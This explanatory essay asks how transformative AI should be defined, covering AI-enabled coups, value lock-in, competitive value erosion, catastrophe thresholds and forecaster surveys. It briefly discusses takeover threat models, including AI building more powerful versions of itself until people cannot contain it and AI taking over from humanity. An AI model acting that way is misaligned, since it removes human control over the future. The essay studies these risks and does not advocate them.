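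There is no agreed formula for combining these factors. A change that affects everyone for a year isn't obviously larger or smaller than one that affects a single country for a century. But some invented cases are fairly easy to judge:

| Invented case | People directly affected | Who could still stop the rulers | Duration | Comparable to the industrial revolution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers use AI to seize a country of 50 million | 0.6% of the world | Other officers, strikers and foreign governments | 8 years | No |
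| The same officers automate the army and police, but no other country copies them | 0.6% | Only foreign governments | 100 years | Not for the world, though perhaps for that country |
| Governments in many countries adopt the same methods | Half the world | Almost nobody inside those countries | Several generations | Probably |
| People in most countries become richer but lose nearly all influence over government and business | Most of the world | Voters in theory, but rarely in practice | Several generations | Probably |
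| A small group takes over the leading AI power and uses its lead to dominate other countries | Everyone | Perhaps nobody | Several generations | Yes |

Forethought thinks a coup in a leading AI power, as in the last case, could be different in kind from other coups. If rapid progress in AI gave one country extreme dominance over all the others, whoever seized that country could in effect control the world. If that country were the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, its government could decide what happened to the other 96%.

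This conclusion depends on how far ahead the leading country is. If other countries had AI that was nearly as good, they could still defend themselves, and the coup would not give anyone control of the world. It would still matter much more than a coup in most countries, because of America's nuclear weapons, alliances and trade. Dafoe adds that the character of the American and Chinese governments could affect what kinds of global institutions are possible. But the coup would differ in kind from other coups, and not just in degree, only if no other country were strong enough to resist.

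A concentration of power would not necessarily be harmful. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that if somebody invented a cheap device that could destroy humanity, it might help if one actor were powerful enough to stabilise the world, perhaps by controlling the technology. Many people would reasonably fear giving anyone that much power. But a broad definition does not have to settle whether they are right, because it measures how much power has moved and not only whether the result is bad.

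### Could AI make governments more accountable?

The same technology might also help citizens control their rulers. Dafoe suggests that people could use AI advisers to understand political questions with less effort and to find others who share an unpopular opinion. AI could also help voters coordinate. For example, an American who prefers a small party might promise to vote for it only if 40% of other voters promised the same, and so avoid wasting the vote. Better translation could help people who speak different languages organise.

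Even surveillance could have safeguards. Some forms of encryption let a computer search data for evidence of a crime without giving anyone access to the unencrypted data. Governments could then investigate serious threats without reading everyone's messages. Citizens might also use surveillance to hold officials accountable.

Dafoe worried in 2018 that useful personal AI advisers might require something close to AGI and therefore arrive relatively late. Some have come sooner, since large AI models can already explain a proposed law or compare two parties' policies. It is much less clear whether better-informed citizens could resist a government that had stronger AI and controlled the police.

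These possibilities are a good reason not to assume that AI will favour dictators, but they do not show that power should be left out of the definition. If AI gave ordinary people far more control over their governments, that would also be a radical change in power, and it would count under Dafoe's definition. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, there might be no large change to count.

### Is AI responsible, or are people?

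Another objection is that calling a dictatorship an "impact of AI" hides the decisions that led to it. People choose to buy surveillance systems, remove legal safeguards and obey illegal orders. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that politics matters more than technology in determining whether surveillance permanently helps authoritarian governments suppress dissent. Two countries could have the same software, and only one might become a police state.

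The objection is right about responsibility. A president who cancels an election is to blame, however capable his AI is. Forethought's scenarios also depend on human decisions, such as rushing robots into service during a crisis. Forethought thinks AI companies and governments could make the risk very low if they started now, for example by ensuring that no single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup.

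But economic changes depend on human decisions too. Governments and investors had to decide how to use steam engines, for example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that past changes on this scale seem to have come from groups of technologies, possibly interacting with other social factors. If a political change didn't count as an effect of AI because it depended on human choices, faster economic growth wouldn't count either.

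A better test is to ask what would have happened without AI. If a popular general used a chatbot to write his speeches but would have taken power anyway, AI had little to do with it. AI was essential if a general with almost no supporters succeeded only because autonomous weapons obeyed him. Many real cases would fall in between. The test would be hardest to apply to gradual disempowerment, because millions of separate decisions by companies, officials and customers would have contributed to the result.

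Forecasters could avoid part of this problem by judging AI by what it could do, as Cotra does, rather than by how people have used it so far. For politics, they could ask whether a small group could use the AI to rule a large country without anyone else's cooperation, if nobody stopped them. This would separate the date when such AI first exists from the date when someone uses it to take power. Laws about who may command military AI might have little effect on when such AI first exists, but they could prevent anyone from ever using it to take power.

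## Does value lock-in count if daily life looks unchanged?

A ruler with an automated army might ignore his subjects for the rest of his life. Value lock-in would last much longer, because the country would still be governed by his values after he died. It could also begin without changing daily life. If a government used AI to make its existing constitution permanent, people would go to the same jobs the next morning and economic growth would stay the same.

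### Values and keyboards

People also use "lock-in" for much smaller things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone apply it to any strong path dependence, where early choices make it very hard to change course later. One of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented for typewriters in 1878 and is still the most widely used layout, although many people think a better one is possible. Anyone can buy a different keyboard, but most people have already learned QWERTY, so no one has to enforce it.

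Dafoe told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people probably overstate how often even this ordinary kind of lock-in happens, where early choices decide which technology wins. He thinks costs and benefits would often have led to the same result anyway. Others argue, for example, that electric cars or wind power would have succeeded much earlier with more investment.

Value lock-in concerns the aims of whoever holds power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), and the philosopher William MacAskill calls theirs the best definition he knows in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors, who until then could have ended up with many different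 values, all come to hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

Under this definition, technology, fashions and even forms of government could change while the underlying values stayed the same. Lock-in can also occur when the people in power are able to change course but never want to. The definition has no exact threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so MacAskill treats lock-in as an extreme form of path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. Stafforini and Vandermerwe's *What is lock in* uses a stricter definition, under which a property of the world is locked in only if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

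### How values could be made to last

Most governments run some risk of collapse every year, and small risks add up. A regime with a 1% annual chance of falling has even odds of surviving for 69 years, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years. To have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, it would need to cut the annual risk to about 0.007%.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make such stability possible. In MacAskill's summary, a dominant country, company or alliance wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the AGI behaves, in several places. The police and army are also AI systems, which obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal machines.

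If people disagree about what the constitution means, they ask the AGI. Working copies of the AGI might drift from their original goals as they learn, so the dominant power reloads the original from time to time to check the copies. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Each step depends on several assumptions:

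| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Store the goals without error | Engineers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, at least one copy survives, and the original can still apply the goal to situations its designers never imagined |
| Have AI systems carry out the goals indefinitely | AI can do the work of police, soldiers and judges, and checks against the original catch any copy that develops other aims |
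| Prevent any challenge | Nobody inside the country can build a rival force, no outside power can overthrow the system, and no new invention defeats it |

Storing a goal is the easiest part, since computers already copy files exactly. Creating the right goal in the first place is much harder, and an exact copy of a badly specified goal preserves the mistake. It is also hard for one power to become dominant, but MacAskill describes two ways values could be locked in without that. Two countries could build AI systems that enforce a treaty between them, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that several powers each kept their own values. He suggests that a defensive advantage between star systems might be permanent, unlike the temporary one that castles and trenches gave.

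Under some of his other mechanisms, a locked-in society would look contented. Parents or governments might be able to choose the preferences of the next generation, so that people sincerely approved of their rulers and did not need to be watched. Individuals might alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. A dictator might live forever, or fill the army with AI copies of himself. All of these mechanisms depend on technology that does not exist yet.

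A group might not need the whole system at the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Its success depends on whether each stage makes the next one safer. If the leaders had a 10% chance of losing power at every stage, they would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

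### Could anything last that long?

MacAskill argues that present choices could have lasting effects, even though empires and ruling families have always risen and fallen. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel is spinning but always settles in one slot. He thinks values have kept changing because rulers die, children do not inherit their parents' beliefs exactly, inventions and disasters upset plans, and outsiders invade. Advanced AI might remove all of these causes.

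The reply shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but not that every cause of change would disappear, and a single remaining cause could be enough. Japan's Tokugawa regime, which lasted between 200 and 250 years, controlled its own people but could not control what foreigners invented. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Then in 1853 an American naval officer, Commodore Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan abandoned the old order and began to modernise.

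Rulers would probably try to lock in their values if they could, since many have tried before. MacAskill mentions Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. He also mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass a few years later. Rulers have sometimes destroyed a small group's beliefs permanently, but it seems much harder to decide what everyone will believe in the future.

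Karnofsky considers lock-in, the idea that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, one of the weakest points in his "most important century" series. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it.

Some people who doubt value lock-in still worry about AI taking over from humanity. MacAskill sees a tension between these views, because AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who considers this a lasting loss must believe that one civilisation could remain worse than another for a very long time. That belief makes it hard to rule out a lasting difference between two futures run by people, though he grants that these might be much more alike than a human civilisation and an AI one.

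He personally estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, which is a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ. He expects most of that reduction to come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is fairly moderate, since most of the variance would remain.

### Does a change have to be irreversible?

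If lasting lock-in is possible, whether it counts as transformative depends on how much permanence matters to the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider practically irreversible change essential to every level of transformation. Under the definition they adopt, a change is irreversible if its effects last a long time, undoing them is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. Electricity qualifies because people now depend on it so much that eliminating it would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. They leave racial and gender bias in AI systems out of their scheme because progress over the past century suggests that people can largely reverse such problems.

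If they are right, lock-in is a condition that changes in growth, power and welfare each have to meet, rather than a separate impact to list beside them. A boom that faded after 20 years would not be transformative, and neither would a dictatorship that soon fell. Value lock-in would still be a distinct kind of change because it concerns values, but its permanence would be required of any transformative change.

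The industrial revolution supports this view. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that historians distinguish it from earlier "efflorescences", or periods of flourishing, because it is commonly thought to have started self-sustaining, accelerating growth. Permanence is therefore part of growth forecasters' benchmark, even if they don't mention it.

Permanence alone does not make a change transformative, or the QWERTY keyboard would count. A lock-in that left daily life unchanged would at first rank low on breadth and extremity, the other two factors Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider. It might still reach their highest level, though they do not discuss this case. That level includes AI that could reverse a social trend people had thought irreversible. The tendency of values to change over the centuries is arguably such a trend, and lock-in would end it.

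They also suggest that very advanced AI could undo changes that now seem permanent, such as the inequalities left by colonialism. Whether a change is practically irreversible therefore depends on what people can do at the time, and a change that nobody can undo now might be easy to undo in thirty years.

Others judge a transformation by its size. Open Philanthropy published a short note on its definition because many readers thought transformative AI meant something like the popularly discussed "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. By Muehlhauser's six measures, even the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars had far smaller effects than industrialisation. The comparison does not depend on whether anyone could have reversed those events.

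There is a good argument for not requiring a transformation to be permanent. Suppose AI freed everyone from disease and unwanted work for 150 years, and then society lost the technology. Several generations would have lived and died in a transformed world, and it would be strange to deny this just because their descendants did not. If permanence were required, people would also have to predict the distant future before they could classify the present.

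Anyone measuring the size of a change has to choose a period to measure it over. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford, points out that lock-in can make a small immediate benefit far more important, because the benefit persists. A change that makes life 1% better for 10,000 years adds up to as much as one that makes life twice as good for a century. A lock-in that nobody notices could therefore be enormous if size means the total effect over time, but minor if size means the largest difference in any one year or if distant generations count for much less.

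### Fixed in 1810, felt later

A change can become inevitable long before people feel it. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810", although most of it came later. In 1810, world income per person had barely begun to rise.

The footnote applies the same reasoning to AI. Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036. It meant that developments in AI might more or less lock in the full impact within a few decades, even if people had not yet felt all of it.

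Nobody in 1810 could have confirmed that the outcome of the industrial revolution was fixed, because its early stages might have been another temporary flourishing. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, calls the revolution a "phase transition", after which the economy no longer worked by the old rules. Such rules can change well before incomes do, but only later events can show that the change was permanent.

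Tracing value lock-in to its causes can also put the date of the transformation too early. MacAskill thinks America's founders may have already shaped the distant future. Their constitution helped liberal values survive and spread for about 250 years. If the United States built the first superintelligence and used AI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would deserve some of the credit, but it would be absurd to date an AI milestone to the eighteenth century.

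Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition avoids this problem because it dates lock-in to when uncertainty falls sharply. In the eighteenth century it was still very uncertain which values would prevail. In an invented example of how the method might work, a well-informed observer estimates the chance that a country's present constitution will still be in force in a thousand years.

| Year | Event | Chance that the constitution lasts 1,000 years | What residents notice |
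|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers build AI able to enforce the constitution | 5% | A story in the news |
| 3 | The government puts the AI in charge of the army and police | 40% | Fewer human officers |
| 8 | The last serious rival signs a treaty that AI systems enforce | 90% | Almost nothing |
| 60 | A popular movement tries to amend the constitution and fails | 97% | They cannot change their own laws |

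Someone who defines transformative AI by what it could do would choose year 0. Year 8 is the best date for the lock-in itself because uncertainty falls most then, but most residents don't feel the effects until year 60. Year 8 is also the more useful milestone for people who want to prevent such an outcome, since they have to act before then. A historian of everyday life might prefer year 60. Karnofsky's definition refers to AI that "precipitates" a transition, which favours an early date because a cause comes before its effects. The drawback of dating lock-in by the fall in uncertainty is that no observer can estimate uncertainty reliably, whereas anyone can see the failed amendment.

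### Locking in good institutions, or the present ones

If a broad definition counts changes by their size, permanent democracy qualifies just as permanent tyranny does. Some lock-in might be welcome. For example, MacAskill thinks two countries might both want a treaty enforced by AI, because it could spare them war or economic conflict.

Locking in even values that seem good could be dangerous, because people might later discover that they were wrong. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances as older scientists die and newer ones replace them. Moral progress may work similarly. If each generation could design the next to share its beliefs, its mistakes might persist.

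A constitution could reduce this danger by protecting the ways people change their minds, such as free debate and the right to amend the law. A permanent right to amend the law leaves far more choices open than a permanent set of laws. Two constitutions could therefore be equally hard to abolish but differ greatly in how many future choices they rule out, and the one that rules out more has the stronger claim to be called transformative.

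The hardest case is lock-in of the present order, since there may be no visible change. Suppose a dominant power in 1800 had made that year's political institutions permanent, when hardly anyone lived in a democracy and slavery was legal in much of the world. Nobody alive in 1800 would have noticed a difference, and even a comparison between 1800 and 2000 would have shown no political change. Yet people in 2000 would have had far less freedom than they actually did.

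Lock-in of the present order therefore counts only if one compares the result with what would otherwise have happened. This comparison is reasonable, and people already make it when they credit a vaccine with preventing an epidemic. It fits Karnofsky's definition less well, because he requires a "transition" and the world would stay the same. Dafoe's definition is easier to meet, because power would have shifted radically if later generations could no longer choose their own institutions.

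Accepting this case risks allowing almost any quiet decade to be called a hidden transformation, because nobody can say with confidence what politics would otherwise be like centuries from now. A claim of lock-in needs some present evidence, such as AI systems that already enforce the rules and that nobody can switch off or overrule.

### Values worn away by competition

Values could also undergo lasting change without anyone choosing the result. Dafoe lists "systematic value erosion from competition" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and kept it on the list in a later overview (Dafoe 2022). Competitors repeatedly face a steep trade-off between pursuing what they value and adapting to gain power and wealth. Those who adapt get ahead, and the others have to follow or lose influence. Gradual disempowerment could partly work this way.

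Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a new technology opens a door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". Japan's encounter with Perry was a dramatic case of this, and Britain's electricity supply was a milder one. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that small local power stations suited Britain's idea of democracy because communities could control them. According to Dafoe, the system survived until the Second World War, when it became too expensive and Britain chose to rely more on a national grid.

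An older example is the agricultural revolution, one of the two revolutions in the standard definition of transformative AI. Farming spread even though, according to Dafoe, the evidence suggests it probably made the typical person less healthy and worse off for a long time before the industrial revolution. If it spread because of competition, as his theory implies, then the agricultural revolution was partly a case of value erosion. It would be inconsistent to use that revolution as a benchmark and then refuse to count a similar change caused by AI.

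Value erosion requires rivals who keep putting pressure on one another, whereas lock-in is easiest when nobody can challenge the people in charge. A government strong enough to end harmful competition could therefore protect values that would otherwise disappear, but it could also make its own values permanent.

It is also unclear whether erosion is irreversible. A country that withdrew from the competition might lose its wealth or independence, so it could not reverse the change alone. But if all the major competitors agreed to stop competing, they might recover much of what they had given up. Erosion would therefore pass Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test only if such an agreement had become impossible, perhaps because the competitors no longer cared about the values they had lost.

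## How bad must a catastrophe be to count?

A definition that counts harm has to separate transformative disasters from terrible ones that did little to change the long-run course of history. Muehlhauser looked for the dividing line by asking what could cause a "reverse industrial revolution", an enormous negative transformative change after which human well-being would fall, within a century or two, to roughly its pre-industrial level or lower. By the estimates he used, world income per person would have to fall by about 97% from its level in 2000 to reach the top of its pre-1800 range, and life expectancy would have to fall by more than half.

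### The deadliest events in recorded history

Muehlhauser searched for precedents among disasters that lasted no more than three decades. For wars and massacres, he started from death tolls compiled by Matthew White, who wrote a book on the worst atrocities in history. He made his own estimates for epidemics.

| Catastrophe | Years (AD) | Share of world population lost |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
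| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Xin dynasty, China | 9–24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty, China | 1635–1662 | 4.6% |
| Influenza pandemic | 1918–1919 | 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | 2.7% |
| Taiping Rebellion, China | 1850–1864 | 1.6% |
| Mao Zedong's rule | 1949–1976 | 1.6% |
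| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 1.4% |
| Joseph Stalin's rule | 1928–1953 | 1% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% |

The three-decade limit excludes the European conquest of the Americas, where the deaths accumulated over centuries and estimates of the original population vary hugely.

As far as Muehlhauser can tell, none of these events was transformative, and none had a lasting effect even on the size of the world's population. He estimates that the Second World War killed more people than any other event in history, yet it is a small kink in the rising line on his chart. Earlier losses do not appear on the chart at all, partly because the population figures for those centuries are too sparse. But he says historians agree that populations usually recovered within a few decades.

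The older figures are very rough. Muehlhauser's figure for the Black Death, about 38 million deaths, is the geometric mean of a low estimate of about 21 million and a high one of about 68 million. In the low estimate, a quarter of Europeans and almost nobody in Asia died. In the high one, 60% of Europeans and 15 million people in Asia died. Both totals include the Middle East and North Africa. On the same basis, the low total would be around 5% of the world's population and the high one around 18%.

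A disaster might also do its worst damage by preventing a later improvement, which no chart would show. Muehlhauser doubts that the fall of Rome delayed industrialisation by many centuries, even though the ancient world had Heron of Alexandria's working steam engine and a geared device that could add and subtract speeds of rotation. Historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, but they seem to agree that it required several conditions at once, and a disaster could have prevented it only if all the other conditions were already in place. Muehlhauser is also unconvinced that the Black Death led to industrialisation by way of the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution, which he calls "a very long chain of speculation".

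### Where the 15% threshold comes from

By Muehlhauser's central estimates, no disaster has quickly killed more than a tenth of humanity, and none since industrialisation has killed more than a twentieth. Nobody can therefore learn from experience how many deaths would reverse the gains of the past two centuries. He quotes Nick Beckstead, who compared humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling but knows very little about trees. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, that person could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

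Muehlhauser still wanted a rough number. He set aside the Black Death and the Mongol conquests because they happened in a mostly Malthusian world, where population growth kept pulling incomes back towards subsistence and there was little upward trend to interrupt. He suggested that derailing modern progress may be easier than escaping that long stagnation was.

He began instead with the First World War and the influenza pandemic, which he treated as a double catastrophe because they came so close together and the war made the pandemic worse. Together they killed about 4.1% of the world's population but did not come close to having a transformative effect. He guessed that he should start to worry seriously about a loss four times as large within three decades. He rounded this from 16.4% to 15% to avoid false precision. Fifteen percent of the world's population was about 1.1 billion people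 when he wrote and would be about 1.2 billion now.

Muehlhauser says he chose the multiplier of four "somewhat arbitrarily", and nothing in the evidence favours it over other numbers. Multiplying the toll of the double catastrophe by two would give a threshold of about 8%, while multiplying it by ten would give 41%.

The influenza death toll is also uncertain. Muehlhauser assumed about 60 million deaths, a compromise between a published estimate of just under 50 million and its authors' suggestion that the true figure might be 100 million. In *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018) used mortality records from 13 countries and British India to estimate a much lower toll of about 17.4 million. Nivel, the research institute behind the study, said in *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global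 deaths* (2018) that totals above 25 million are not realistic.

If the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, that was 5.4% of the world's population, according to Our World in Data, and Muehlhauser's method would give a threshold of about 25%. If it killed only 17.4 million, or about 1%, the Second World War becomes the worst shock since industrialisation, and the threshold falls to about 12%, four times the war's toll. The threshold is lower because modern societies would have survived less than Muehlhauser thought, which gives less reason to be confident that they could survive something larger.

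Muehlhauser's threshold only marks the point at which he would start to take the possibility of a negative transformative change seriously, so even a precise threshold would not define such a change. A disaster could kill a fifth of humanity, and the survivors could rebuild within 50 years. Most of a 97% fall in income per person would have to come from what followed the deaths, such as the collapse of trade and government or the loss of technical knowledge.

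Muehlhauser thinks far fewer than a billion deaths could be enough, depending on how they were distributed. He gives global authoritarian rule as an example of a transformative harm that would not need to kill that many people. Of his six measures of well-being, the share of people living in a democracy is the only one that such a regime would certainly reduce. He does not say whether that would be enough or whether he expects the other measures to fall too. Anyone who counted a world dictatorship as transformative even if it kept its subjects rich and healthy would have to give political freedom a great deal of weight.

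### What forecasters call a catastrophe

Forecasters often set the threshold at 10% and allow much less time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that counted a disaster as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The survey included a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The median AI expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of this size a 2% chance by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The median for a catastrophe from any cause in the rapid scenario was 15%.

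The same institute ran a tournament in 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Both groups apparently thought humanity would survive most such catastrophes, so it matters a great deal whether the survivors could recover.

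According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the 10% threshold. By Muehlhauser's central estimates, the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests both fall just short, and both took longer than five years. His high estimate for the Black Death might reach 10%.

The shorter period can also exclude a disaster that Muehlhauser's threshold would include. If AI-enabled wars killed 3% of the world's people in each of six successive five-year periods, they would kill nearly 17% over three decades without meeting the institute's definition of a catastrophe. A plague that killed 12% in a single year would meet that definition but not Muehlhauser's threshold.

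The 2026 survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Respondents most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A tenth of humanity, by comparison, is over 800 million people, and $100 billion is about 0.1% of a year's world output. An event that just met this lower threshold would therefore be serious but nothing like a reverse industrial revolution. The two kinds of event may still be connected, because some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a larger one could happen.

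Another of the institute's studies, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, asked about an outcome closer to Muehlhauser's, because it includes how the survivors live. It asked how likely AI was to cause a major decline in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction within a thousand years. The median answer was 30% among people sceptical of AI risk and 40% among people concerned about it. But nobody can compare the result with the past. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run measure of how people felt about their lives, because researchers have only recently begun to collect one.

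### How growth figures misread a disaster

A test for faster growth would miss a collapse in output, like the one in the pandemic imagined earlier. A forecaster could add a second test for sudden falls in output per person, the usual measure of living standards. But this measure averages only over survivors. If an epidemic kills a third of a country's people and output falls by a quarter, output per person rises by 12.5%.

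Something like this happened in parts of Europe after the Black Death, which reached England and Spain in 1348. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) compare wages adjusted for prices with output per person in three places.

| Place | Real wages of unskilled workers by 1350 | First change in GDP per person | Rest of the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Down about 20% | Down 6% | Wages rose dramatically, and GDP per person rose less |
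| Northern Italy | Up 87% in Florence | Down about 1.5% | Both rose by similar amounts |
| Spain | Down 9% | Down 3.3% | Both fell steeply |

Florence lost an estimated 60% of its people. Anyone who looked only at the wages of its building labourers would have thought the city was in a spectacular boom. Workers in the nearby countryside did worse, because the authorities let wages rise in the city but not on farms, and food had become extremely expensive.

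According to Jedwab and colleagues, the plague had two opposing effects on income per person. It killed people but left the land, so each surviving worker had more land to farm, which raised income. This is the Malthusian effect. But the plague also disrupted trade and made it harder for people to specialise, which lowered income. They call this the Smithian effect, after Adam Smith. In northern Italy the Malthusian effect seems to have been stronger. In England, the government restricted wages while consumer prices rose by 27% in two years, so workers were poorer at first and gained only later. Spain already had plenty of land and too few people to work it, so losing more people made the country poorer.

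The wage gains lasted in only some parts of Europe. Elsewhere, as Jedwab and colleagues note in a separate paper, more births and fewer deaths eventually cancelled them. Wages also don't reflect much of what people suffered. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities before the plague, and their neighbours and rulers killed or expelled about half of these communities during it.

A modern economy depends much more on trade and specialised skills than on farmland, so output per person would be less likely to rise after a similar loss of life. Output per person could still mislead forecasters if a disaster killed mainly the poorest people, because the survivors' average income would be higher. The share of people living in extreme poverty could mislead them too, because it would fall. Of Muehlhauser's six measures, only life expectancy reflects deaths directly, and he believes it recovered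 quickly after every major disaster before industrialisation.

One remedy is to change what counts as growth. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Willem Jongman, who calls the Black Death "a blessing in disguise for the survivors" but does not count their higher incomes as economic growth. For Jongman, growth requires population and income per person to rise together for a long time. His rule would keep a forecaster from mistaking the effects of a plague for an economic boom, but it would not show that a catastrophe had happened.

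### Is extinction an impact of transformative AI?

If AI killed everyone, world output would be zero, and output per person would be undefined because nobody would be left to divide it among. Muehlhauser sets every measure to zero in that case. He says that a supernova that destroyed all life on Earth would clearly have a transformative negative impact, and the same reasoning would apply to AI.

The main argument for counting extinction is that no larger change is possible. It would be odd to call AI transformative if it killed 15% of humanity but not if it killed everyone. Karnofsky chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as benchmarks because he believes they brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", and extinction would be more fundamental and more permanent than either. He also lists global catastrophes among the developments that could be transformative,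 so he probably did not intend to exclude the worst of them, even though his definition requires a transition, which could be read to imply that people go on to live in some new way.

People often discuss extinction and transformation separately. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that researchers and executives use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and warns that there is no scientific way to work it out. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda puts extinction under catastrophic risk, and faster growth and lock-in under the trajectory of civilisation. This division is convenient for research, but it does not show that extinction is a different kind of effect, since the institute also names extinction as one of the two ways in which AI might significantly affect humanity's long-term future.

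The choice makes little difference for many feared scenarios. Axios describes one in which AI helps build more powerful versions of itself until people can no longer contain it. AI that could defeat all of humanity could almost certainly also speed up the economy, if people could use it for that. It would therefore meet Cotra's growth-only definition before it harmed anyone.

A narrow system is much harder to classify. Suppose a program can only design pathogens, and a small group uses it to release a disease that kills everyone. The program has not taken over anyone's job, changed how governments work or sped up any other science. If it counts as transformative AI, the term covers both this program and systems that could run the world economy, which would require very different preparations. Vaccines and tighter controls on laboratories might stop the disease but would not help with mass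 unemployment.

The date of the milestone would also depend more on the group than on the program, which might exist for ten years before anyone misused it. Cotra avoids a similar problem by assuming that people use AI wherever it is profitable. A forecaster could assume that a small group tries to kill 15% of humanity, and ask whether AI would enable it to succeed. But this assumption is much less realistic than Cotra's, because most firms want to make money and hardly anyone wants to kill a billion people, so AI could pass the test long before a catastrophe became likely.

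It may also be difficult to decide whether AI caused a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute found that respondents disagreed. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial risks even without AI. If any use of AI is enough, almost every future war or pandemic will count. A more sensible test, as with coups, would be whether the disaster would have happened without AI. A biological attack would probably not count if the group behind it had only used a chatbot to translate a laboratory manual, but it would count if the group had no biologists and relied on AI for the whole design.

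The program's narrowness is not a good enough reason to exclude it. Karnofsky deliberately left room for narrow AI, and early steam engines did little except pump water out of mines. A disease that killed a large part of humanity could also change much else. Jedwab and colleagues, for example, link the Black Death to the end of serfdom in western Europe and the growth of stronger states. Excluding the program because of what it cannot do would add a test of capability to a definition that was supposed to depend only on impact.

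## How does counting power and harm change a forecast?

A forecaster who also counts a seizure of power or a catastrophe as transformative will usually get an earlier date than one who counts only economic growth. This follows from the broader definition alone, whatever AI turns out to be able to do.

Suppose AI counts as transformative if growth accelerates, power shifts radically, or a catastrophe occurs. The milestone is then reached when the first of these happens, so it is at least as probable by any date as each event on its own. For example, it is reached by 2045 in every future where growth accelerates by then, and perhaps also in some where only power has shifted. Adding a fourth event could bring the milestone forward but could not delay it.

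### An invented example

How much earlier the date becomes depends on how likely each event is. In this example, the yearly chances are invented: 4% for a growth acceleration, 2% for a radical shift of power and 1% for a catastrophe. The rates are constant and the events are independent, meaning that the arrival of one does not change the chance of the others.

If an event has a yearly rate *r*, the probability that it happens within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), and the median wait is ln 2 / *r*. For growth alone, the median wait is 0.693 / 0.04, or about 17 years. For whichever of the three events happens first, the rates add up to 7%, and the median wait is 0.693 / 0.07, or about 10 years. Broadening the definition alone shortens the median wait by about seven years.

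An event's chance of coming first is its rate divided by the total rate. Growth comes first in 4/7 of cases (57%), a shift of power in 2/7 (29%) and a catastrophe in 1/7 (14%).

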